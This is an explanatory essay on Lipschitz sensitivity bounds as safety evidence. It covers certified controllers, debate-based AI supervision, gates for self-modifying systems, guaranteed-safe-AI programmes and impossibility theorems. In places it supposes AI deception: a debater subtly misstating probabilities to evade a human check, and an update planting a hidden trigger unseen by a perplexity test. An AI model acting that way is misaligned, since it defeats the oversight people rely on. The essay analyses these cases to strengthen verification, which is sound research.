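The basic problem affects networks of any size, because they all add rounded numbers. Large networks also need upper bounds on their spectral norms, perhaps even more than small ones do, since underestimates multiply across layers. But Murray measured the loss of certificates only in dense networks with at most about 4 million parameters. When he widened the hidden layers of a HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. The float64 measurements limited it to 1.4 points.

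Low precision is a greater obstacle than width. Murray's certifier gave no certificates in float16. It rejected the CIFAR-10 network because the limit on rounding error for a sum of 3,072 products was larger than the products' total magnitude. In bfloat16, the format in which Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt, numbers have eight significant binary digits, so the limit reaches that magnitude at about 256 products. This worst case assumes that the hardware also adds in bfloat16. Many accelerators multiply in low precision but add in float32, which makes the errors much smaller. Murray leaves the analysis of such hardware to future work.

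LipNeXt's bound of 1 also depends on its matrices being orthogonal, and rounding the stored weights can make them slightly non-orthogonal. If 100 layers each had a norm of 1.001, the product of their norms would be about 1.105, and a radius calculated with L = 1 would be about 10% too large. Gram iteration on the stored weights could correct the bound for this error, but it would not account for rounding while the network runs.

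Murray's theory does not cover transformers, even in float32. It requires activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, but computing softmax or GeLU involves rounding. The theory also does not yet cover residual connections.

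## Where has a sensitivity bound supported a safety argument?

Sensitivity bounds have supported safety arguments most clearly in feedback control, where a controller repeatedly measures a physical system and adjusts it. The neural networks there are small, their outputs have physical units, and engineers can often state which conditions are dangerous. Researchers have also proposed using sensitivity bounds in advanced AI, to check long chains of reasoning with few human judgements and to decide which changes an AI system may make to itself.

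### Gains around a loop

Suppose a small neural network controls a heater. Every minute it reads the room temperature and sets the power for the next minute. One extra unit of power makes the next reading 0.5 degrees higher, and the network has a Lipschitz bound of 1.6 units of power per degree. (For simplicity, the room keeps no heat from earlier minutes.)

When someone opens a door, the temperature changes by 1 degree. The network then changes the power by at most 1.6 units, which changes the next reading by at most 0.8 degrees. The reading after that changes by at most 0.64 degrees, and the effect dies away. If disturbances of up to 1 degree arrive every minute, their combined effect is at most

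1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 degrees.

In general, let a be the gain of the room (degrees per unit of power) and b the gain of the controller (units of power per degree). The small-gain condition requires a · b to be below 1. Disturbances of up to D can then shift the temperature by at most D/(1 − a · b). If the network's bound were 2.5, the product would be 1.25, and the bound would not rule out each disturbance growing by 25% a minute.

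Rescaling makes a classifier's Lipschitz constant meaningless without its margins, but it does not affect this condition. Measuring power in different units multiplies one gain and divides the other by the same number, so their product stays the same.

A loose bound can make a stable loop fail the test, as it would here if the network's true constant were 1.6 but the best provable bound were 2.5. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) lists stability analysis among the uses of tight bounds. The paper starts from a method that is more accurate than multiplying spectral norms. The computation in that method's main step grows with the cube of the number of neurons, which makes it impractical for large networks, though not for a controller with 64 neurons.

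Even a network that holds the room steady at 45 degrees can satisfy the condition.

The condition also doesn't depend on the direction in which the controller acts. Suppose the tilt x of a pole balanced on a cart grows by 20% per step if nobody intervenes. With a control action u, the next tilt is 1.2x + u. The controller u = −0.7x halves the tilt at every step, while u = +0.7x has the same Lipschitz constant but nearly doubles it. A controller that does nothing has a constant of 0, so it meets any upper limit on sensitivity, yet the pole falls. Such a limit therefore can't prove that the pole stays up.

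### From a finite grid to every state

Engineers use a Lyapunov function v to prove that a controller moves a system toward its goal state. The function assigns 0 to the goal and a positive number to every other state, like the energy of a ball in a bowl. If every step from every non-goal state with v ≤ c lowers v, the system stays in this region and eventually settles at the goal.

The region contains infinitely many states, but a computer can check only finitely many. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses Lipschitz constants to extend a finite check to the whole region. The method checks a grid of states and requires v to fall by more than a fixed allowance at each one.

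The allowance follows from three constants: L_π for the controller, L_f for the next state as a function of the current state and the action, and L_v for the Lyapunov function. Let τ be the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. Moving from a grid point to a state within τ changes the action by at most L_π · τ, so it changes the next state by at most L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ. The value of v after the step therefore changes by at most L_v times this amount, and the value before the step by at most L_v · τ. If v falls at every grid point by more than

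L_v · (L_f · (1 + L_π) + 1) · τ,

it also falls at every state in between.

For the pole with u = −0.7x, let v be the size of the tilt. The constants are L_v = 1, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7, so the allowance is 3.04τ. With 100 evenly spaced grid points between −1 and 1, τ is 0.01 and the allowance is about 0.03. Since v falls by half the tilt, grid points with a tilt of 0.07 or more pass, which proves that v falls wherever the tilt is at least 0.06. The check fails closer to the goal, although the controller works there too. A finer grid shrinks this unproven region but never removes it. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that a small region around the goal is stable.

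The grid check would reject u = +0.7x because v rises at every grid point. The calculations at the grid points show that the controller acts correctly there, and the Lipschitz constants only extend this result to the states in between.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also handle systems whose dynamics are only partly known. A statistical model learns the dynamics from measurements and gives a range for each prediction, and the check uses the worst value in the range. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, provided the ranges are reliable and the real system satisfies the assumed Lipschitz constant. A system whose state can jump, such as a walking robot when its foot hits the ground, may violate that assumption.

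The researchers tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to keep upright. The controller was a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the initial model used too small a mass and ignored friction. As the program collected data, the region it classified as safe grew, and the pendulum never fell. But they found the theoretical ranges too cautious and used narrower ones. With these, the stated probability applies to each state separately, so the chance of an error somewhere in the region could be much higher.

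Random disturbances such as gusts of wind need a different condition, because a single gust may raise v even under a good controller. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) requires a non-negative function V to fall by at least ε on average at each step outside a target region. The system then reaches the region with probability 1. The condition also bounds the average time this takes. If V starts at 12 and ε is 0.05, the average is at most 240 steps, because V would otherwise have to fall below zero.

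One network learns V, and a verifier searches for states where the condition fails and adds them to the training examples. Averaging over random disturbances does not increase a Lipschitz constant, so the same kind of allowance can cover the states between grid points. The average also needs a proven bound, because sampling gives only a statistical estimate. Lechner and colleagues obtained proofs for neural controllers on two simulated tasks.

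*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the number of checks by also bounding how fast the slope changes. If the slope changes by at most H per unit of distance, an estimate that uses the slope at a grid point is off by at most H · τ²/2 at distance τ from that point. With H = 3 and τ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.00015, far less than the allowance of 0.03 in the pole example. The program starts with large cells and splits only those where the proof fails. The paper reports successful tests on six simulated systems with disturbances, and much shorter verification times than earlier methods. It also reports that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of state dimensions.

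### How many checks does a region need?

Suppose every point of an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 must lie within 0.1 of a checked point. If the checked points form a regular grid, the farthest points from them are the centers of the grid cells, at a distance of √n/2 times the spacing. The spacing can therefore be at most 0.2/√n, which requires 5√n checked points along each side, rounded up.

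| Dimensions | Checks along each side | Total checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 12 | about 250,000 |
| 10 | 16 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 784 | 140 | more than 10^1,682 |

A pendulum's state has two dimensions, angle and speed, while an MNIST image has 784, one for each pixel. The balls of radius 0.1 around the checks must cover the whole cube of possible images, so their total volume must be at least the cube's. That requires more than 10^1,437 checks, so a cleverer arrangement would not make the image case feasible.

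A loose Lipschitz bound further increases the number of checks needed. Doubling the bound halves the permitted distance between a state and its nearest check, so the number of checks grows by a factor of about 2ⁿ in n dimensions. In the pole example, v falls by 0.5|x|, so the drop has a true Lipschitz constant of 0.5, about a sixth of the calculated 3.04. An overestimate of that size requires about six times as many checks in one dimension and almost 8,000 times as many in five.

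Splitting only the difficult cells helps when most of the region passes by a wide margin, but it doesn't remove the underlying growth. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) likewise describes exact verification as hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks.

### Errors over many steps

When a system acts repeatedly, each step's result feeds into the next step. If each step can multiply the difference between two inputs by up to ρ, then T steps can multiply it by up to ρ^T. Over 100 steps, the difference can grow by a factor of about 13,800 if ρ = 1.1, but shrinks to at most about 0.00003 of its original size if ρ = 0.9.

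New errors may also arise at every step. If each one is at most e, the total after T steps is at most

e · (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵀ⁻¹).

For e = 0.001, the limit after 100 steps is about 138 when ρ = 1.1, but when ρ = 0.9 the total never exceeds 0.01, however long the system runs. A factor slightly above 1 may still be acceptable for a short task, since 1.1^10 is only about 2.6.

A factor calculated from separate constants can be far too large. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) derives the factor L_f · (1 + L_π) for one step of a controlled system. For the pole, the factor is 2.04, which allows a small difference to grow by a factor of about 10³¹ over 100 steps. The controller actually halves every difference at each step, so almost nothing remains by the end.

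Measuring distance differently sometimes gives a better factor. Suppose each step replaces two quantities (p, q) with (2q, 0.3p). One step can double the Euclidean distance between two points, but two steps together multiply each quantity by 0.6. If the distance measure weights differences in q by 2.58, each step multiplies distances by about 0.77. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* trains a controller together with such a distance measure and uses bounds on ranges of values to prove that distances shrink.

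### Human judgements in a debate

Small errors can also accumulate over a long argument. Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on tasks too large for people to check completely. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person judges a small part of the dispute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies tasks with many steps, some of which require human judgement. Its example is a review of research on caffeine and learning, where one step is to judge whether a study has a clear methodological flaw.

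If every question has a fixed answer, system A writes out all its steps, system B flags one as wrong, and the person checks only that step. This version requires no Lipschitz assumption.

But people often disagree, so the more realistic version gives each question a probability of "yes", such as 75%. At each step, A states this probability, and the two systems jointly draw a random number that determines the answer. B can stop the process and dispute the stated probability. Human raters then answer that one question many times, and A loses if their share of "yes" answers differs too much from the probability A stated.

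A could misstate every probability slightly without being caught, because a finite number of ratings cannot reveal a very small error. Suppose a task involves 1,000 questions and succeeds only if every answer is "yes". If the true probability of "yes" is 99.85% for each question, the task succeeds 22% of the time. If A overstates each probability by 0.14 percentage points, to 99.99%, the predicted success rate rises to 90%, which reverses the likely conclusion.

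Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the task is K-Lipschitz in the human judgements. This means that if the probability of a "yes" judgement changes by at most t for every question, the probability that the whole task ends in "yes" must change by less than K · t. The assumption concerns the procedure that combines the judgements. It does not require any neural network to be Lipschitz or involve a distance between texts.

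The proof treats all of A's undetected errors as if the task had used a slightly different group of people, whose answer probabilities each differ from the true ones by less than 1/d. The protocol sets d to at least 150K, so the Lipschitz assumption limits the change in the final probability to K/d, or at most 1/150. An honest system wins with probability at least 60%, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result increases reliability.

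The number of human ratings grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. Some ordinary tasks don't meet this condition. For example, K is about 0.8√T when a task takes a majority vote over T questions on which people are almost evenly split. If the task instead picks one of the T answers at random, K is about 1 for any T.

Even then, the published formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed question. The number does not grow with the length of the task, but it is far too large for ordinary use. (The researchers also checked the theorem with proof software, using different constants.)

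The protocol needs K in advance, and a plan written in ordinary language does not come with a value for K. Underestimating K would allow A's small errors to change the result. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of human answers are the right standard, and the researchers leave open what happens when people are wrong about some questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops related protocols that use a single AI system instead of two competing ones.

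### A safe distance for self-modification

A Lipschitz bound can also apply to changes in a network's weights. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers an AI system that repeatedly proposes updates to itself, with a gate that accepts or rejects each one.

Suppose engineers have verified that a robot controller stays at least a distance m from every obstacle on a list of routes. If changing the weights by a distance D moves the robot's path by at most L · D, every update smaller than m/L is safe on those routes. This is the certified radius argument applied to weights instead of inputs. For a controller with 240 weights and L = 13.75, the radius was 0.0208, and all 200 updates tested inside it were safe.

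Scrivens contrasts this gate with one that classifies updates as safe or unsafe from their features. Under certain assumptions, if the classifier's risk of accepting unsafe updates falls fast enough to keep the total risk finite, the expected number of useful updates it accepts is also finite. A gate that accepts only updates within a ball proven safe can keep accepting them indefinitely with no risk.

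The contrast between classifiers and the ball gate is weaker than it appears. The theorem about classifiers assumes that any set of updates that can include safe ones can also include unsafe ones. A classifier that uses distance from the trusted weights as its feature applies the same rule as the ball gate, and it violates this assumption because a proven ball contains only safe updates.

Being able to accept updates indefinitely also doesn't mean the system can improve indefinitely, because every accepted update keeps the weights inside a fixed ball of radius m/L around the original weights. To go further, the engineers must verify new weights and calculate a new ball around them, which means repeating the computationally demanding check that the gate was supposed to avoid.

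The largest experiment in the paper uses the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2. Scrivens added small trainable matrices with 147,456 weights and trained them briefly on text from Wikipedia. Scrivens measured safety by perplexity, which expresses a model's average uncertainty as a number of equally likely next tokens. Perplexity was 16.3 after training, and an update counted as safe if it kept perplexity below 32.6.

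By this measure, all 50 random updates inside a ball of radius 2.53 were safe, as were 92 of 100 updates outside it. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random changes and multiplied the estimate by five, so the result is not a proof. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on this estimate and says its proven bounds cover only systems with up to 17,408 weights.

Random changes are unlikely to find the steepest direction in 147,456 dimensions. If perplexity changed along only one direction, the slope measured along a typical random change would be about 1/384 of the true slope. The largest slope from 100 attempts would usually be less than 1% of the true one, so multiplying it by five would still give an estimate that is far too low.

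The tested radius also came from a cap rather than the formula. With a margin m of 16.31 and an estimated L of 0.168, m/L gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at half the length of the vector of trained weights, which is 2.53. The eight unsafe updates were all more than 1.5 times that distance away, or more than about 3.8. If any of them was closer than 97, the estimated L was too small and the uncapped rule would have accepted an unsafe update.

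The bound allowed perplexity to change by about 0.43 inside the ball, but the largest observed change was only 0.05. This gap suggests that the bound is loose, although Scrivens interprets the small change as evidence that it is tight.

A separate calculation gives proven radii for transformers, including 0.00018 for GPT-2. These figures match 0.3 divided by the number of layers and by each layer's own constant. They therefore seem to omit how much later layers can magnify a change, although the paper's derivation includes this factor. If each of the 11 layers after the first could magnify changes tenfold, the permitted change in the first layer would shrink by a factor of 10¹¹.

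Even a correct bound on perplexity would be weak evidence of safety. An update could plant a hidden trigger for dangerous instructions without changing the model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text, and a model could become much worse at predicting that text without becoming dangerous. The experiment tests whether updates preserve general language ability, but a gate against harmful behaviour would need to measure that behaviour.

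### What the successful cases share

The successful control cases have few dimensions, a known set of unsafe states, and disturbances measured in the norm of the bound. The pendulum, for example, has only two state dimensions, and the engineers know that it must not fall. They can measure disturbances as changes in its angle and speed, the same quantities that the proof uses.

Engineers can sometimes reformulate a larger problem to give it these features. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) studied a network that reconstructs images from a radio signal. Noise affects every value in the signal, but an error in the receiver's estimate of the signal's phase rotates all the values by the same angle. They described this rotation with two numbers instead of treating its effect on each value as a separate disturbance. For phase errors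 of up to 10 degrees, this raised the number of certified cases from 19 to 192.

They also penalised a large Lipschitz bound during training, which reduced it from 215.6 to 25.5 for their largest network. The certified limit on the average error per colour value fell from above 1, which excludes nothing on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.08. In a test with real radio equipment and one image from each CIFAR-10 class, the largest error was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128 for that test. The Lipschitz bound helped to make the network verifiable, but the final certificates came from tracking ranges of values inside the network.

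*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) gives an example of a certificate that does not refer to an unsafe outcome. Its networks use brain signals to infer which movement a person is imagining. Under attack, accuracy fell by 25.7%, while the certificate remained valid for all nine people. The certificate required only that the outputs obey the Lipschitz bound, which they always do if the bound is valid. It did not compare the change in output that the bound permits with the margin.

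## Could any global property certify that a general system is safe?

Proving that an AI system has a Lipschitz constant of at most K does not establish that the system is safe, however small K is, as two short proofs show.

### A constant model and a swapped one

A model that gives the same answer to every request has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so it meets every upper limit on sensitivity. It is still unsafe if that answer would be harmful in response to at least one request.

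Nobody would deploy a model with only one answer, so the developer might add evidence that the model distinguishes well between different requests. This does not rescue the conclusion. Let c(x) be the model's score for complying with a request x and r(x) its score for refusing, and let the model choose the higher. Write F(x) = (c(x), r(x)), and swap the two scores to get G(x) = (r(x), c(x)). The Euclidean norm and the maximum norm ignore the order of the entries, so

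‖G(x) − G(x′)‖ = ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖

for every pair of requests. F and G therefore have the same global Lipschitz constant and the same local constant around every input. Their margins are equal too, so they have the same certified radii and abstain on the same requests. But G complies wherever F refuses. If F refuses exactly the dangerous requests, G complies with exactly those.

Any measure that ignores which score belongs to which action gives F and G the same result, so it cannot certify one without also certifying the other. A single labelled example can separate them, because the label gives information about acceptable behaviour that no analysis of slopes can provide. Suppose refusing is the only acceptable response to a request, and F scores 1 for complying and 3 for refusing. Then F passes, and G, with those scores swapped, fails.

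### Global properties that name an output

Some properties hold for all inputs and also state which outputs are acceptable. One example is a monotone response, where the output may only rise when a certain input rises. Suppose a small network in an insulin pump sets the dose from a blood glucose reading g and a list z of other measurements. Insulin lowers blood glucose, so the engineers require that a lower reading never leads to a larger dose:

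if g ≤ g′, then dose(g, z) ≤ dose(g′, z), for every z.

They can build this requirement into a network of ReLUs and weighted sums by making every weight on a path from the reading to the dose non-negative. The dose then never falls when the reading rises, because neither a ReLU nor a sum with non-negative weights falls when its inputs rise.

Monotonicity rules out a reversed pump that delivers the largest permitted dose minus the usual one, although that pump has the same Lipschitz constant as the original. It also lets engineers extend a test result to other inputs without defining a distance between them. If the pump gives no insulin at a reading of 4, it gives none at any lower reading with the same other measurements. But a pump that always gives the same dangerous dose is also monotone, so the engineers still need the test at 4.

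A property that forbids an action under a stated condition rules out more. Suppose a light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance to a robot's cell, sets b to 1 when something interrupts a beam and to 0 otherwise. The arm must never move while b = 1. The network limits its scores for moving and stopping to the range from −10 to 10, and the software then subtracts 25 · b from the score for moving. When b = 1, the score for moving is at most −15 and the score for stopping is at least −10, so stopping always scores higher and the arm stops.

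This proof covers every camera image and every possible set of weights. The arm is commanded to stop even if the network always prefers moving or someone has swapped its two scores. But the proof certifies only the command, so a worker could still be hurt if they are already inside the cell, a beam is faulty, or the arm brakes too slowly.

Both requirements depend on knowledge of insulin or robot cells. For a general assistant, the corresponding requirement might be that it never gives harmful advice. Software can easily guarantee that an assistant never sends any text on a fixed list, but harmful advice can take endless other forms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why a better specification is hard to write. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world. Forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful would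 require a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, and a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it.

### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI, the programme proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or proves a limit on the probability of failure, assuming the world model is right. Without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between inputs and outputs. Such a proof could show that "the arm never moves while b = 1", but "the arm never hits a worker" concerns an outcome, so proving it requires a model of the arm and the worker.

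A Lipschitz bound could serve as a lemma, an intermediate step in such a proof. Suppose a network chooses a vehicle's direction from a camera image once a second. The specification allows the vehicle to drift at most 0.5 metres from the planned line before the next correction. According to the world model, the vehicle travels at 20 metres per second, and vibration moves the image by at most 0.5 in Euclidean distance. If the network's Lipschitz bound is 2 degrees per unit of that distance, vibration changes the direction by at most 1 degree. A vehicle that starts on the line then drifts at most 0.35 metres in a second, which is within the limit.

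The bound only limits how much the disturbed image can change the direction. The vibration limit and the speed come from the world model, and the 0.5 metres comes from the specification. The engineers must also show that the network would have chosen the planned direction without vibration.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by the safety each would provide if it worked. The lowest level has no world model. Above it come black-box simulators, then models audited by experts, then models derived from physics. The top level also has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. They think this level is possible for sensors but not for social phenomena. A general assistant acts mostly through people, so a global property this strong is least available where the assistant would need it.

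An imperfect world model can still support a weaker guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000, so a guarantee for a system that runs for years needs an extremely accurate model or frequent new checks.

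In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) rely more on software that carries its own proof. The hardware would check the proof and refuse to run any program without one. They expect that the most powerful of these programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy for formal proof. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would convert them into ordinary code with proofs. Lipschitz bounds for neural networks would then have only a small role in the finished system.

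### From a gatekeeper to verified components

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme on guaranteed safe AI since 2024. ARIA (2025) gave the budget as £59 million and described the aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents.

Within the year, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that this was because general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), he also told The Guardian that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, and that the realistic course is to control and limit the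 damage.

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moves £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

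Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall for connections such as those between parts of a power grid. Such a firewall could block an attack even by an AI system more capable than any present one, because the proof does not depend on the attacker's skill. The firewall would not determine whether an AI system uses its legitimate access well.

The planned tools include the Lyapunov functions and learned certificates that worked for small controllers. A learned certificate can be hard to find but easy to check, so finding one is a suitable task for AI. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must still audit.

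### Objections to the programme

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but argues that papers about it claim too much. One of his reasons is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. This fairly describes existing language models, but LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 1. Its designers chose layers that keep the proof short, which suggests that the number of parameters matters less than whether the designers planned for a proof.

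He also says that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. Murray found false certificates, so the problem is real, but his separate allowance for rounding eliminated very few certificates on MNIST. Nobody has shown that a comparable allowance would leave a useful certificate for low-precision transformers.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection to world models is harder to answer. If a proof is relative to a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and others can challenge them. This is an advantage, but the assumptions can still be wrong.

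They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because the system only needs to predict the results of the plan it chooses to succeed, while a verifier needs a model that is accurate for every output the system might produce. The system's predictions may also be encoded in weights that nobody can interpret.

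Human behaviour is a particular difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can allow a set of possible reactions instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier must then prove safety for each reaction. This avoids false precision, but it can make the specification impossible to meet. If a user might do anything with an answer, even correct advice on sharpening a kitchen knife could lead to an injury. To certify any useful answer, the engineers must exclude some reactions, and they need evidence that those reactions won't occur.

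The dispute is clearest for machines that synthesise DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to require a proof of safety before they operate. Hatfield-Dodds replies that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

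A synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens is a narrower and more realistic requirement, which Dalrymple and colleagues list among their near-term goals. Engineers could specify it by comparing each sequence with a list of dangerous ones, but a new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list would pass. The narrow requirement therefore doesn't support their more ambitious example, in which an AI system proves for any given sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit.

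A proof must also apply to the system that is actually running. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, since a regulator needs good reason to believe that a supplier's proof applies to the system in question. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet sees only its answers and can't tell which weights produced them. The hardware checks that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would help, but someone would have to inspect the hardware.

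Finally, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified conventional software can replace general AI. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming it at some tasks, and the risks of those systems would remain. He also does not think that restricting AI to tools that only give advice would last, because a user can ask such a tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically and repeat. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of approaches that includes testing, and do not claim that theirs should replace all others. They point out that verified sensors or secure login systems would be valuable even if the larger programme fails.

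### What the impossibility theorems prove

The proof of the light-curtain rule works for a network of any size and complexity. The rule is therefore a counterexample to the intuition that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. Some critics hold that no proof of safety can exist, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several such doubts, including this one.

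Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program is safe. For any program P, we can build a program Q that first runs P without showing its output and then prints something harmful. Q is safe exactly when P never finishes. An algorithm that could judge the safety of every program could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

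Rice's theorem concerns procedures that must handle every possible program, so some individual programs can still be verified. A program that only prints "hello" is easy to verify, and so is a standard sorting algorithm. A developer needs a proof for only one system and may choose a system that makes the proof easy.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines this theorem with two other ideas to conclude that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system over the full range of inputs, and a tractable one finishes in time polynomial in the number of parameters.

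For ordinary feed-forward networks, the argument relies on the known result that verifying them is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient method gives the right answer for every network. For systems that can simulate any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, but concedes that deployed language models with a fixed context length and finite precision are not such systems. Both results concern a verifier that must decide every case in a large class correctly.

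Agarwal's other main theorem assumes that a verifier learns about a system only by trying finitely many inputs. A misaligned system could then give the same answers as an aligned one on those inputs and behave differently elsewhere. This is a sound objection to testing alone, but a verifier can also read the weights. In Agarwal's own example, a system with a single parameter θ outputs 1 for every number above θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. No finite set of tests separates all aligned systems from all misaligned ones, but a verifier that reads θ can always tell them apart by comparing it with 0.05.

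With a Lipschitz bound, a finite number of tests can be enough to certify a region, as in the grid check for the balanced pole. That check is incomplete, because it failed to certify the area near the goal even though the controller works there, but it never certifies a region where the controller fails.

An incomplete verifier can cover every input if it rejects some acceptable systems, although Agarwal describes incomplete verification as covering only a limited region of inputs. For example, a verifier can bound a network's sensitivity over all inputs by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers. This bound can exceed the true sensitivity, so the verifier may reject networks that are within the limit. Despite the paper's title, its theorems don't rule out a sound and tractable certificate over all inputs for a well-chosen system.

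The paper's experiment also covers infinitely many inputs, since Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to give an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square. A method that uses the weights to compute ranges of possible values proved this for 49% of the square, but for the whole square it could prove only that the output is at least 0.0002. Agarwal attributes this gap to the theorem about finite tests, but that theorem concerns a different kind of verifier. The computed ranges become loose over large regions, so checking many small squares separately might have certified more. The output may also fall below 0.5 in places, because the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

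*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) reaches similar conclusions from a different construction. It starts with a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that does something catastrophic exactly when its inputs make the formula false. The system is safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of values. No efficient method is known for checking this for every formula, so none is known for judging the safety of every such system. Again, the difficulty comes from requiring one verifier to handle arbitrary systems.

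Yao replies that worst cases matter more for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals will look for edge cases. This is a good reason to demand proofs that cover every input, but it doesn't show that developers must be able to verify every system. A buyer can reject anything too hard to verify, whether a human or an AI supplied it, as Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would.

The paper also claims that safe systems are extremely rare, making up a share of 2 to the power −2ᵐ of systems with m yes-or-no inputs. This assumes that exactly one pattern of behaviour is safe. With m = 10, there are 1,024 possible input combinations, and the share would be less than 1 in 10³⁰⁸. If the system only has to avoid a forbidden action in ten of these combinations, about one in a thousand patterns is safe. Even if safe systems are rare, people may still be able to design one, just as they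 can write correct sorting programs, which are also very rare among all programs.

Yao also states a theorem that the robustly safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, so a random choice would almost never hit one. This is false if safety leaves any margin. For example, suppose a network has the score b + w · x for x between 0 and 1, and counts as safe if the score is always positive. With b = 1 and w = 0, it stays safe when either weight or both change by less than 0.5, so the safe settings fill an area. Yao's proof sketch is about the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, which can have measure zero even when the safe region does not. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear systems (0.372%) fell below the chosen risk limit, while a set of measure zero would almost certainly have contained none.

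Yao's point about conflicting specifications is stronger. Different groups may each forbid a reasonable set of outcomes but together forbid every outcome. If one group forbids an assistant from answering a question about abortion pills and another forbids it from refusing, no system can satisfy both. Better verification cannot resolve this conflict because the groups disagree about what to verify.

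### A conditional argument

A sensitivity bound can still be part of a valid safety argument if other premises supply what it lacks. Let d be a distance between inputs, ρ a fixed radius and m an allowed change in the output. The argument needs four premises:

- Reference behaviour: at each reference input, the system's output and every output within m of it are acceptable.
- Distance: whatever is acceptable at a reference input is also acceptable at every input within ρ of it.
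- Bound: the running system's output never changes by more than m when its input moves by at most ρ. A Lipschitz bound L proves this if L · ρ ≤ m, apart from rounding.
- Coverage: every input the system will act on lies within ρ of a reference input.

By coverage, any such input x lies within ρ of some reference input r. The bound puts the output at x within m of the output at r, so the output at x would be acceptable at r. By the distance premise, it is also acceptable at x. This argument excludes the harmful constant model and the swapped model, because both fail at the reference inputs.

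The heater network from the control example can satisfy all four premises. Its bound is 1.6 units of power per degree. If engineers test every half degree from 10 to 30 degrees (41 tests), any reading in this range is within 0.25 degrees of a tested reading, so the power differs by at most 0.4 units from a tested value. If each tested value is at least 0.4 units inside limits that are also right for the neighbouring readings, the heater's power is acceptable at every reading in the range.

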